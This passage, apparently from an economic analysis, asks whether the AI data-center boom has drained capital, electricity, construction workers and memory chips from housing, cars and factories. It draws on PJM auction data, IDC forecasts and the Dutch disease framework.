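If the effect of every deal had lasted, the 14 deals together would have raised the ten-year yield by about 0.53 percentage points. But AMRO notes that research from the Bank for International Settlements suggests the effect is short-lived, in which case the lasting total could be only a few hundredths of a percentage point. AMRO's estimate could also be too low, because investors often expect a large deal and sell other bonds before the announcement. With only 14 deals, a few unusual days could change the average substantially.

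AI has probably raised long-term rates by more than the 0.05 percentage points Goldman estimated, because companies have sold far more debt since August and Goldman didn't count cash that once went to buybacks. Krugman may be right that AI is the biggest single cause of higher rates, but ING's estimate and AMRO's data give that claim little support.

### Bringing Goldman's estimate up to date

Goldman estimates that a 0.05-point rise in interest rates displaced $10 billion of business investment, or $2 billion for each hundredth of a point. The ten-year yield was up about 0.9 points at the start of December. If AI caused one-fifth of that rise, as ING's estimate suggests, it raised rates by 0.18 points and, by this rough measure, displaced about $36 billion of investment through borrowing costs. If AI caused half, which would be closer to Krugman's view, the loss would be about $90 billion.

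Adding Goldman's roughly $40 billion for other tech and construction brings the total to between $75 billion and $130 billion a year. That is well above Goldman's $50 billion, but at most a third of the $400 billion decline in other investment relative to GDP.

These figures assume that the effect of a rise in rates is proportional to its size, and that companies have had time to respond. Many plan a year or more ahead, so part of the loss may not come until 2027. But if yields rose because investors expect faster growth, companies outside AI may expect it too and keep investing despite higher rates.

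Goldman's $10 billion also leaves out most of housing, because it counts investment lost by companies. The user cost example showed that housing responds to interest rates far more strongly than most business equipment does. Households that put off buying because of a 7.3% mortgage rate would add to the total.

### Was the displaced investment worth more?

Displacing other investment makes a country poorer only if that investment would have been more valuable than the data centers. Krugman gives two reasons to doubt that companies put money where it earns the most. First, the tax code, especially after the One Big Beautiful Bill, effectively subsidizes data centers, so a company may build one that wouldn't be worthwhile at full cost. Second, companies make expensive mistakes even without subsidies. Meta spent about $80 billion on the metaverse, its virtual-worlds project, and then largely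 gave it up.

Krugman (2026) also worries about jobs. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, he cites an estimate that a large AI training campus costs about $8.2 billion, and says that a finished data center typically employs 50 to 150 people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. At that rate, $8 billion invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs.

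The comparison exaggerates the effect on employment when unemployment is as low as it was in 2026. A worker who doesn't get a job in a new factory will usually find one elsewhere, perhaps in an older factory with worse machines. Displaced investment is then more likely to hold down that worker's pay than to raise unemployment.

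## Are data centers taking electricity, workers and memory chips from other industries?

Slok says AI is draining electricity and workers as well as capital. Data centers have also caused a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which he doesn't list. AI can hurt other users of these inputs by leaving them with less or making them pay more for the same amount.

### Electricity

Data centers use roughly 4 to 5% of US electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects that they will use 9 to 17% by 2030. The share is already far higher in some places. Data centers in Northern Virginia used more than a quarter of the power that the state's main utility produced in 2024, according to The Economist's *How America's AI boom drives growth*.

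US electricity demand grew by only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019. It grew by 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2025, which the federal Energy Information Administration attributes to data centers (EIA, 2026). In June the agency forecast that demand would rise by about 2% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, from 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 to 4,271 billion and then 4,397 billion (Reuters, 2026).

Other industries aren't using less electricity. The EIA expects industrial customers to use 1% more in 2026 and 4% more in 2027, according to Facilities Dive. They might have used even more without the data centers, but at the national level the harm has to come mainly through prices.

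Average electricity bills rose 7% in the first part of 2025, and The Economist blames data centers for at least some of that. The EIA expects household prices to rise fastest along the East Coast, by up to 7% a year for two years. Utilities there attribute the increases to more expensive fuel, the cost of protecting the grid against extreme weather, and the cost of serving rising demand, though only the last of these has much to do with AI.

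### How one grid passes on the cost

The clearest evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes Northern Virginia. PJM's customers pay for electricity and also for capacity, a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts the peak, adds a reserve, and holds an auction in which it accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity. Every plant it accepts gets the same price.

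Suppose PJM needs 100 megawatts, and existing plants offer that much at $30 per megawatt a day or less. Customers pay $3,000 a day. Then new data centers raise the need to 105 megawatts, and the owners of the last five ask $300 per megawatt. All the plants now receive that price, so the total rises to $31,500 a day. The data centers pay $1,500 of that for their five megawatts, and everyone else's bill goes from $3,000 to $30,000 although they use no more than before.

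Something similar happened in the real auctions. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. Each delivery year begins in June.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Did a price cap apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | Yes |
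| 2027/28 | $333.44 | Yes |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | Yes |

Data centers account for nearly all the recent growth in electricity demand. PJM's peak forecast for 2027/28 was about 5,250 megawatts higher than the forecast it used a year earlier, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of that increase, according to PJM (2025). Older plants had also closed, which used up the region's surplus generating capacity just before demand began to rise sharply.

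PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much existing and expected data centers add to the auction's cost by calculating what the cost would have been without them. Egan (2026) reports in *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* that they accounted for about $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total for 2028/29. Over the last four auctions, they added $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, according to BTW Media.

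The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 a year for each person in the region. Other customers pay less than that, because data centers pay part of it themselves and, as PJM (2026) points out, customers whose suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts don't pay the auction price. But the figure would be higher without the cap, which kept the 2027/28 auction from costing $9.9 billion more, according to Utility Dive. The estimate also includes data centers that don't exist yet, so customers are paying for some demand that may never arrive.

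New Jersey buys its capacity through PJM's markets and bears the full effect. Average bills there rose by 17 to 20% in 2025, partly because of the auctions. According to an estimate in Utility Dive, the monthly capacity charge for a factory that draws 10 megawatts will probably also rise, from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. If the factory runs around the clock, the increase comes to about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. American industrial customers typically pay about 8 or 9 cents in total, so the increase is serious for an aluminum smelter but minor for a company that assembles furniture.

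Prices jumped in 2025 and have stayed near the new level since. The last two auctions cleared at almost the same price, so most customers should notice little change in their bills in June 2028.

PJM's July 2026 auction attracted only 525 megawatts from new power plants and upgrades to old ones, less than 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought, even though the price was eleven times as high as in 2024/25. The auction ended 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM considers necessary for reliability. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permitting and a worldwide rush for generating equipment, which has made gas plants much more expensive to build. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, while a power plant has to earn money for decades, and power plant developers don't know how many of the planned data centers will be built.

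Most of the extra money therefore goes from electricity users to the owners of existing power plants. So far it has bought very little additional power.

### Can a new data center lower other people's bills?

Utilities have large costs that don't depend on how much electricity they sell. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants and wires, plus 5 cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour. If it sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, it has to charge 15 cents for each to cover its costs. If a data center then buys another billion and the existing plants and wires can handle it, the fixed costs are spread over more sales and the price falls to 14.1 cents. But if the utility needs new plants and lines that cost more than $100 million a year, the price rises. At $200 million a year, it would be 15.9 cents.

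Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found in 2025 that growing demand had tended to hold electricity prices down. From 2019 to 2024, average retail prices generally rose less in states where electricity use grew more. This fits the case where the grid has spare capacity. It doesn't contradict the PJM figures, because customers there didn't start paying the high capacity prices until June 2025. An average price can also fall simply because large users, who pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, make up a larger share of electricity use.

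A data center can therefore help other customers where the grid has spare capacity, or where the data center pays for whatever the utility has to build. PJM no longer has spare capacity, and its auction charges old and new customers the same price, so higher demand raises everyone's costs until someone builds more power plants.

### Electricians, plumbers and other construction workers

Building a typical data center takes roughly 1,600 to 1,700 workers, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. A finished one employs only 50 to 150, according to figures Krugman cites. The AI boom therefore creates demand mainly for construction workers, especially electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists, and that demand lasts only as long as companies keep starting new projects.

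Data center developers pay some skilled workers more than $200,000 a year, including signing bonuses. In *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, explains that developers also cover overtime, travel, meals and housing to bring in crews from other parts of the country. Labor costs matter little to developers compared with the income from opening sooner. Contractors also have a reason to prefer this work, since Goldman found that it earns them more than twice the usual margins.

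Pay for employees of nonresidential electrical contractors rose 6.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.6% at residential ones. That gap was the widest since at least 2000, according to the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG also found that in the 12 states where data center construction is heaviest, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists has risen by nearly 7% a year since early 2024, compared with about 4% across all industries nationwide.

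Employment has moved in the same direction. Housing contractors cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while contractors for data centers, factories, offices and other nonresidential buildings added 80,600. Even if everyone who lost a housing job had moved to nonresidential work, they would have filled only about a third of the new jobs.

Oxford Economics, a consulting firm, tried to estimate how many workers homebuilding has lost by comparing the ten states with the most data center spending with the rest of the country (Once, 2026, *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce*). In the typical top-ten state, nonresidential construction employment has outgrown residential by 13.2% since late 2021, compared with 3.5% elsewhere. For electricians, plumbers and similar trades, the gap is 17.7% in the top-ten states and 4.6% elsewhere. Oxford Economics estimates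 that up to 45,000 more people would be building homes if the top-ten states had followed the pattern elsewhere.

That is a little over 1% of the roughly three million people who build homes in the United States, and it is an upper limit. The comparison starts a year before ChatGPT came out, and several of the ten states differ from the rest in other ways. Arizona, for example, was building huge chip factories during those years, which need many of the same trades. The wage evidence is weaker still. Oxford found that pay had risen faster on commercial buildings, a category that includes data centers, than on industrial buildings, and that the difference was larger in the top-ten states. It calls this result "suggestive", and the comparison doesn't include homebuilders' wages.

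### Did data centers take these workers, or did housing let them go?

In the example with 100 workers, everyone already had a job, so the booming sector could grow only by taking people from elsewhere. American construction in 2026 was not that busy. Total construction spending in June was 3.2% lower than a year earlier, the 11th month in a row below the previous year's level, according to KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026). Costs had risen, so the actual amount of building fell by more. Construction job openings declined in August even though data center construction was up 46% over the year, as reported in NAHB's *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026). (NAHB is the National Association of Home Builders.)

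Data centers may be giving work to electricians who can't find enough of it in homebuilding. Matthew Martin, who wrote the Oxford briefing, thinks the buildout is "cushioning the effects of a weak housing market" for now. Simonson attributes the slump in homebuilding mostly to high mortgage rates and to house prices that are high relative to incomes.

Residential pay supports them. In Corden and Neary's simplest model, homebuilders would have to match what data centers offer, but the pay gap has widened. A raise of 2.6% is also below recent consumer price inflation, and employers desperate to keep their electricians would probably offer more. Either the two groups of electricians don't compete for quite the same jobs, or homebuilders don't have enough work to justify higher pay.

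Yet many builders say they can't find workers. In September, an average of 47% reported shortages across nine trades, up from 42% in April 2025. That is higher than at any time in the 2004–2006 housing boom, when builders started more than 1.8 million homes a year, compared with about 1.36 million in 2025. Fewer projects and more reported shortages suggest that the supply of workers has shrunk, and Paul Emrath of NAHB points to data centers as a major competitor for them.

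Lower immigration is another likely cause. Nearly two-thirds of builders in a private survey reported that immigration enforcement had affected their staffing, according to EconoTimes' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Surveyed Builders Report Labor Effects From Immigration Enforcement* (2026). NAHB (2026) reports that job-site raids also frighten away people who are allowed to work. KPMG found that counties affected by enforcement from 2008 to 2013 built fewer homes, and that new-home prices rose 12 to 17% within three years but construction wages did not rise.

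The two causes should affect different trades and places. Data centers raise pay for electricians and plumbers, especially in Virginia and Texas. Immigration enforcement removes workers from trades that employ many immigrants, such as roofing and drywall, including in places without data centers. Data centers therefore seem to explain the pay gap for electricians, while a nationwide shortage across nine trades probably has more to do with immigration.

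The effect of data centers is easier to see near the sites. Building costs in the major data center markets are rising about twice as fast as the national average, according to Oxford Economics. Contractors in Georgia reported that competition for skilled workers was affecting other projects (Hansen, 2026, *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*). A homebuilder in Atlanta is more likely to lose a crew to a data center than one in Maine.

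Labor shortages of all kinds raised builders' costs by a median of 4.2%, according to NAHB's survey. If builders passed on the full amount, the monthly payment on a new house would go up by about 4%. Krugman's figures imply that higher mortgage rates raised the payment by about 14% between the start of the Iran war and October. So even if data centers caused all the labor shortages, they would have added less than a third as much to the payment as higher rates did.

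Traveling crews can relieve a local shortage of electricians within weeks, but training a new electrician usually takes four or five years. There are currently enough electricians for the houses people can afford, but there might not be if mortgage rates fell and people could afford many more.

### Why AI memory leaves less for phones

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND keeps files even when the power is off. AI processors use a form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of chips placed right next to the processor so that data reach it faster.

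Manufacturers make ordinary and high-bandwidth memory from the same kind of silicon wafers, on many of the same machines. Micron, one of the largest producers, has estimated that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. Suppose each wafer yields one unit of ordinary memory. A factory that switches 30 of its 100 monthly wafers to high-bandwidth memory then makes 10 units for AI customers and 30 fewer units of ordinary memory for everyone else. Data centers also buy large amounts of ordinary DRAM and NAND for their servers, which leaves even less for other buyers.

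AI orders and long-term supply agreements now account for about half of all available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to the market research firm IDC. Gangwar (2026) reports IDC's December forecasts in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. Samsung's average memory price more than tripled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, and IDC says prices are still rising.

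Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most. If a $100 phone contains $20 worth of memory, and memory prices rise by 220%, the phone costs $44 more to make. The buyer of a $40,000 AI chip can absorb a much larger increase. IDC estimated in February that about 171 million phones a year that used to sell for less than $100 would no longer be viable, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Shipments to Fall 13% in 2026*.

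| IDC forecast from | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +1.9% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | About −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | About $585 | −12.6% |

*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gives the August figures for 2026. By December, IDC had become slightly less pessimistic about 2026 but much more pessimistic about 2027, when it expects companies to ship 953 million phones. That would be almost 25% fewer than in 2025 and the first annual total below a billion since 2012.

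The PC market is similar. IDC (2026) expects shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. Shipments grew 3% in the first quarter of 2026, but IDC attributes this mainly to people buying early to avoid higher prices.

The rise in the average phone price exaggerates how much more people will pay for the same model. IDC expects the average to rise 28.7% in 2026, partly because there will be fewer cheap phones. It counted 533 million phones under $200 in 2025 and expected 285 million in 2026. If these phones cost $130 on average in both years and the average price of all other phones didn't change, the overall average would still rise by about 20%, because cheap phones would make up less of the total. This calculation overstates the effect of having fewer cheap phones, since some leave the category only because their price rises past $200. IDC's prediction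 that every major brand will raise prices by 10 to 30% is a better guide to the increases buyers will face.

New factories take years to build, and IDC expects their first output to go to AI. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) warned that the shortage could last well into 2027. A year later, IDC expected relief only in the second half of 2028, and some in the industry reportedly think it could take until 2029 or 2030.

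### What the memory shortage means for American industry

Most memory factories are in Asia, so making more AI memory takes few workers from American employers, but Americans pay for it through higher prices. From December 2025 through April 2026, computer software and accessories accounted for about 18% of the average monthly rise in core inflation, though they make up just over 1% of the index, according to a column in the Taipei Times. The category includes software, so memory can't explain all of that rise, but higher memory prices give the Fed another reason to keep interest rates high.

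The memory chip shortage resembles the case Corden and Neary describe in which the price of energy, an input for other industries, rises. American companies that put memory in their products have higher costs and may sell less as a result. But factories abroad assemble most of the phones and many of the PCs that Americans buy, so much of the lost production is also abroad.

Cars matter more for Slok's claim. They use memory for touchscreens and driver assistance, but it is a small part of their cost. If a $50,000 car contains $150 of memory, a 220% price increase adds $330, or less than 1%, which is too little to explain a slump in car sales by itself. A shortage can do far more harm. In 2021 carmakers had to stop assembly lines because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars, but IDC's forecasts for phones and PCs don't establish that this is happening again.

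### Which shortage has the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for memory chips. Those for AI are made on the same production lines as the rest and take up about half the capacity, which has left other buyers with higher prices and fewer devices. The evidence is next strongest for electricity. In PJM's territory, the market monitor estimates that data centers have directly raised costs, but there is no such estimate for the whole country, and industrial customers' power use is still rising. The evidence is weakest for workers, since high mortgage rates and immigration enforcement could explain most of what homebuilders report.

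For Slok's claim about housing, however, competition for workers matters more than competition for electricity or memory chips. A house contains very little memory and builders use little electricity, but they need electricians to finish a house.

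## Have housing, cars and factories weakened because of AI?

Homebuilding has shrunk since 2021, but most of the decline came before AI spending was large enough to cause it. Builders started more than 1.6 million homes in 2021 (Prenon 2026, *US Housing Starts Drop to Lowest Level Since July 2020*). The annual rate peaked at 1.8 million in 2022, then plunged as the Fed raised rates (Baker 2026, *Interest Rates and Housing*). Builders started about 1.36 million homes in 2025.

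In October 2026 builders started homes at an annual rate of 1.309 million, 9.9% more than in September. The margin of error in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Construction, October 2026* (2026) is 16.8 points either way, so starts may not have risen at all. Ten months of data are more reliable, and McBride (2026), in *Housing Starts Increased to 1.309 million Annual Rate in October*, calculates that starts from January to October were 1.1% lower than in the same months of 2025.

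Over those ten months, permits for single-family houses fell 4.2%, while permits for buildings with at least five homes rose 3.6%. In October, single-family permits were 12.9% lower than a year earlier and at their lowest level of 2026. This may be an early effect of the autumn's jump in mortgage rates.

Sales of existing homes are weaker still. They fell to an annual rate of 3.75 million in October, the lowest since August 2010, according to Veiga (2026), in *US home sales slumped in October to slowest pace*. The historical norm is about 5.2 million, but sales have been close to 4 million since 2023. Interest rates can explain this. An owner who borrowed at 3% in 2021 would have to take out a new mortgage at more than 7% to move today, so many owners stay put. Competition for electricians can't explain it, because selling an existing house doesn't require any construction. Lichtenberg (2026),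 in *Existing home sales just hit their lowest level since 2010*, points out that almost nobody is in foreclosure, unlike in 2010.

The average rate on a 30-year mortgage was 7.21% at the start of December, up from 6.19% a year earlier, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). Mortgage rates were just under 6% before the Iran war began in late February, and they have eased only slightly since peaking in early October.

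Investment in housing, including renovations, was 3.7% of GDP in the second quarter, compared with a long-run average of roughly 5% (NAHB, 2026). In the third quarter it fell at an annual rate of 3.3%, while investment in information-processing equipment rose 37.4%, according to *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That contrast seems to fit Slok's argument, but housing had been shrinking for most of the time since 2022, when the AI boom had barely started.

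### How much of the housing slump could AI explain?

How much AI has weakened housing depends mostly on how far it has raised mortgage rates. Mortgage rates followed the price of oil for much of 2026, but that link has been unreliable since about October, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Jump Higher* (2026). Sen (2026), in *The Housing Bear Case Needs Both 7% Rates and a Weak Economy*, saw the change earlier. Oil fell from about $105 a barrel to $92 in the second half of September, yet Treasury yields rose to their highest level of the year, which Sen attributes to a stronger outlook for growth.

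Sen also observed that when oil fell below $70 in early July, mortgage rates stayed at 6.5% or higher, about half a point above their level before the war. Oil may still explain some of that half point, because it had cost less than $60 at the start of the year. AI is only one possible cause of the rest, along with tariffs, the federal deficit and everything else that had changed since February.

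Between 2021 and 2025, mortgage rates rose by about 3.5 percentage points and annual housing starts fell by about 240,000, or roughly 70,000 for each point. If that relationship holds and AI added 0.18 points to long-term rates, the figure based on ING's estimate, it would reduce starts by about 13,000 a year, or 1%. If AI added 0.45 points, half of the past year's rise, the reduction would be about 32,000. Even if builders responded twice as strongly, AI would reduce starts by less than 5%.

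Baker thinks lower rates could bring housing starts back to at least 1.5 or 1.6 million a year, which is 200,000 to 300,000 more than now. AI accounts for a small part of that gap by any of these estimates. The calculation is crude because demand for houses was unusually high in 2021 and builders take time to respond to rates. Some of the loss from this autumn's increase in rates is therefore still to come.

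Builders also reported rising costs for energy and materials in November, when their confidence was at its lowest in 14 years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. housing starts rise in October, but homes remain expensive* (2026). Tariffs have made many building supplies more expensive, and immigration enforcement has left builders with fewer workers. They also have a surplus of unsold finished houses, which gives them little reason to start more, however many electricians are available. The surplus suggests that weak demand is holding back construction more than a labor shortage is.

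### Cars

Car sales haven't closely followed interest rates since 2021. Americans bought about 15 million new cars and light trucks in 2021 and fewer than 14 million in 2022, when carmakers couldn't get enough chips. Sales then recovered to almost 16 million in 2024, even though the interest rate on a typical five-year car loan from a bank had risen from about 5% to more than 8%. Some of those buyers had been waiting for cars that weren't available earlier, which offset part of the effect of higher rates.

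AI adds little to a car buyer's monthly payment. In the earlier example, two extra points of interest added $37 a month to the payment on a $40,000 loan. If AI raised car loan rates by 0.18 to 0.45 points, the range used above for long-term yields, it added $3 to $8 a month.

Fuel and tariffs cost households more than that. Gasoline prices rose 28% in the year to August, according to *Kevin Warsh's Fed has a rent problem* (Pringle, 2026). A household that uses 500 gallons a year and used to pay $3.20 a gallon now spends about $37 more each month. It pays this whether or not it replaces its old car, so the main effect on car sales is to leave less money for a loan. The United States has also taxed imported cars and parts heavily since the spring of 2025. A tariff that raises a car's price by $2,000 adds about $40 a month to a five-year loan at 7%, and higher memory chip prices add a little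 more.

Any weakness in car sales in 2026 therefore has at least two likelier causes than AI. Tariffs also make it hard to detect Dutch disease from imports' share of car sales, because tariffs lower that share while Dutch disease raises it.

At least one carmaker is trying to profit from the boom. Ford is starting to make batteries for the power grid, as Sen noted in a May column republished by Advisor Perspectives. Workers and machines that could have made car batteries will make batteries for the electricity industry instead, which is close to the standard resource movement effect. But Ford had already scaled back its plans for electric cars, so some of that capacity might have stood idle without the AI boom.

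### Factories

Spending on factory construction fell 20% in the 18 months before Sen's column. Sen attributes the fall to the Trump administration ending much of the previous government's support for green industries. Spending had roughly tripled between 2021 and 2024, so even after the fall it was still about twice its 2021 level.

Factory employment peaked at about 12.9 million in early 2023 and declined slowly for more than two years. The timing is equally consistent with the AI boom, the rise in interest rates, and the end of the pandemic, during which people had bought furniture and appliances instead of going out. From 2025, tariffs also made steel and imported parts more expensive for American manufacturers.

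The decline seemed to stop in 2026. Sen reported that manufacturing and construction employment was growing, and that the Institute for Supply Management's index of new factory orders had been higher in each of the previous four months than at any time since the first half of 2022. Sen thought the outlook for industry was the most solid since the Fed began raising rates in 2022, and credited hyperscalers' spending.

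The comparison with Corden and Neary's model is imperfect because American manufacturers sell to data centers, while manufacturers in the model only compete with the booming sector for workers. Orders at GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, grew 71% in a year, and Caterpillar's sales of power generation equipment grew 48%. In the third quarter, investment in industrial equipment rose at an annual rate of 24.7%. Figures for manufacturing as a whole can't separate generator factories, which gain from the boom, from furniture factories, which may lose welders to it.

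Trade figures for the third quarter give Slok's claim some support. US exports fell, as they would under Dutch disease, and imports rose. Together these changes took 3.3 percentage points off the annual rate of GDP growth in the first official estimate. But some of the imports were AI equipment, and companies were also building up inventories, which added 1.6 points to growth and probably increased imports. A single quarter is also too short to show a trend.

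### Do high rates raise rents?

Less than a week before the Dutch disease note, Slok argued in Apollo's *The "Higher Rates, Higher Rent Doom Loop" Is a Big Problem* that a housing slump could prolong itself. In his account, high interest rates lead builders to build less, which raises rents, and higher rents push up inflation and keep rates high. If he is right, even a small initial rise in rates caused by AI could hurt housing for years.

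Jim Parrott and Mark Zandi made much the same argument in June 2024, saying that the Fed's main tool against inflation was adding to it, according to Fortune (2024). Housing costs in the consumer price index were then rising by more than 5% a year. By August 2026 they were rising by 3%, although mortgage rates had stayed near or above 6% throughout. Consumer prices overall were rising by 3.4%, so housing costs were holding the average down.

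Rents slowed because a great many new apartments opened in 2023 and 2024. Sen (2026) explains in *7% Mortgage Rates Will Push Apartment Rents Up Faster* that developers built them in response to rapid rent growth in 2021 and early 2022. Developers then cut back, and the national vacancy rate has been falling since February 2026. The loop could therefore have been working all along, with the new apartments masking its effect on rents.

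The first step in the argument, that high rates reduce building, is well supported for houses but less so for apartments, where most of the effect on rents should arise. Starts of buildings with two or more homes were 17.1% higher in October than a year earlier, according to McBride. But the share of apartment investors who named interest rates or the cost of capital as their biggest obstacle rose from 17% in the first quarter to 45% in the third, according to a survey by John Burns Research and Consulting. An index of development activity from the software company Northspyre also fell in October to its lowest level of 2026, though Kaufman (2026) notes in *Developers Shelved the Projects. The Shortage Just Got a Date* that Northspyre doesn't directly blame the cost of money.

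Economists disagree about the second step, from less building to higher rents, because high rates also affect what tenants can pay. Dolan, in *If Fed hikes spurred rent inflation, markets should relax*, cites a San Francisco Fed paper's estimate that a one-point increase in the policy rate lowers rent inflation by 3.2 points, but only after two and a half years. When high rates reduce hiring, young workers may stay with their parents or share apartments, so landlords compete for fewer tenants. If that estimate is right, higher rates eventually lower inflation through rents instead of raising it.

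Sen thinks 2026 could be different. After 2022, job growth slowed quickly, from more than 500,000 a month to about 150,000 two years later. Sen didn't expect one or two rate increases to cause a similar slowdown. People who keep their jobs but can't afford a 7% mortgage keep renting, which adds to the demand for apartments. The rise in rents is limited, though, because the house they would have bought is still there and its owner may rent it out.

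Recent employment figures weaken Sen's premise. Employers added only 29,000 jobs in September, by the first estimate, and cut 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data*. If hiring stays that weak, 2026 will look more like the years the San Francisco Fed studied.

The last step, from rents to inflation, is mostly arithmetic. Slok points out that owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, makes up about a quarter of the consumer price index. If it rises one percentage point faster, inflation rises by about 0.25 points. The effect is smaller in the index the Fed targets because that index gives housing less weight.

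*The Supply Problem in the Fed's Framework*, from the research group Employ America, makes the more convincing case for the loop and stresses how long high rates last. A year of high rates delays some projects, but several years leave a country with too few homes when demand recovers. On that view, the homes not built in 2026 would raise rents toward the end of the decade. That later rise in rents can't explain why mortgage rates were above 7% in October.

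### Slok's November notes

A month after the Dutch disease note, Slok described a healthy economy. On November 16 he wrote that higher rates had "done so little to slow the private economy" because companies and homeowners had locked in low rates during the pandemic. The federal government had not locked in low rates, and its yearly interest bill had risen from about $500 billion in 2020 to about $1.25 trillion. In other notes that month, he wrote that AI creates far more jobs than it displaces, and he described strong consumer spending and a long run of low unemployment.

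Most of this is compatible with harm to a few sectors. Housing investment is only 3.7% of GDP, so a 10% fall would subtract less than 0.4% from GDP. That loss would hardly be visible in total growth, which ran at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Dutch disease also normally occurs in a country that is getting richer.

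Locked-in mortgages also help explain why first-time buyers lose out. They have to borrow at the new rate, while a family with a 3% mortgage keeps making the same payments and can spend freely. First-time buyers made 29% of home purchases in October, compared with a historical share of about 40%. Low unemployment and Slok's claim about jobs also support his argument, because a boom that creates many jobs has to find people to fill them.

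The claim about cars is harder to reconcile with the November notes. If households at all income levels keep spending, as Slok says, it isn't clear why they would stop buying cars, which people usually replace when they feel secure.

Slok's explanation of inflation also changed. On November 14 he attributed it to strong demand, partly from AI, and to "supply shocks to imports, labor and energy". By these shocks he presumably meant tariffs, lower immigration and the Iran war, which are the main rival explanations for the weakness he had blamed on AI in October.

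According to Lichtenberg, David Kelly, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, calls it a "silver lining" for markets that weak housing restrains growth and inflation during the AI boom. On this view, the housing slump leaves room for AI to expand. Slok's October note depends on a stronger claim, that AI's expansion caused the slump.

### What would a convincing test compare?

A good test would compare otherwise similar places with and without many new data centers. Suppose housing permits fall from 1,000 to 900 in a year in a county with a large data center project, and from 1,000 to 940 in a similar county without one. The data center reduced permits by 40, because the other 60 would probably have been lost anyway. Researchers could make the same comparison for electricians' pay, the time it takes to finish a house, and employment at local factories.

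Oxford Economics bases its estimate that homebuilding has lost up to 45,000 workers on a comparison of this kind, but between whole states. The Census Bureau's permit figures allow an even rougher comparison between regions. The South includes three major data center markets: Northern Virginia, Texas and Georgia. If data centers were taking many workers from homebuilders, homebuilding should have done worse there than in other regions.

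| Region | Single-family permits, January–October 2025 | January–October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 49,400 | 43,600 | −11.7% |
| Midwest | 108,800 | 108,300 | −0.5% |
| South | 463,500 | 449,400 | −3.0% |
| West | 164,600 | 152,100 | −7.6% |

Housing permits fell 3.0% in the South, less than the 5.8% drop in the other three regions combined. But regions this large can hide a serious labor shortage around Atlanta or Dallas. Developers also build data centers where land is cheap and permits are easy to get, and those conditions help homebuilders too. The comparison is even less clear because workers travel. An electrician who leaves Ohio for a data center in Virginia worsens the labor shortage in Ohio, which is supposed to show what happens without one.

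Regional comparisons also don't capture AI's effect on interest rates, which matters more for housing. A homebuyer in Maine pays about the same mortgage rate as one in Virginia, so if AI raises that rate, both places issue fewer building permits and the difference between them stays the same. Researchers could measure this effect by extending AMRO's method to check whether mortgage rates rise and homebuilders' shares fall on days when hyperscalers announce large bond sales.

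For factories, a better test is to compare regions with different electricity prices. Plants on PJM's grid and similar plants on grids with spare capacity face the same interest rates and tariffs but different power costs. If the PJM plants cut production more after capacity prices jumped in June 2025, that would be good evidence that data centers harmed them, especially if plants that use little electricity showed no such difference.

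## Would the harm outlast the boom?

In American counties with a lot of oil and gas, manufacturing has tended to grow during resource booms. Allcott and Keniston (2018), in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?*, compared these counties with others that have little oil or gas underground, using census records of individual factories from the 1960s onward. Wages in the oil counties rose during booms because too few people moved in to fill the new jobs. In Corden and Neary's simplest model, those higher wages should have shrunk local manufacturing. But many factories supplied the drillers or made goods that sell mainly nearby, and their gains outweighed other manufacturers' losses. Only makers of widely traded goods with no ties to oil and gas showed signs of shrinking.

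Like the regional comparison of housing permits, this one can't capture whatever affects every county equally, such as interest rates and the dollar.

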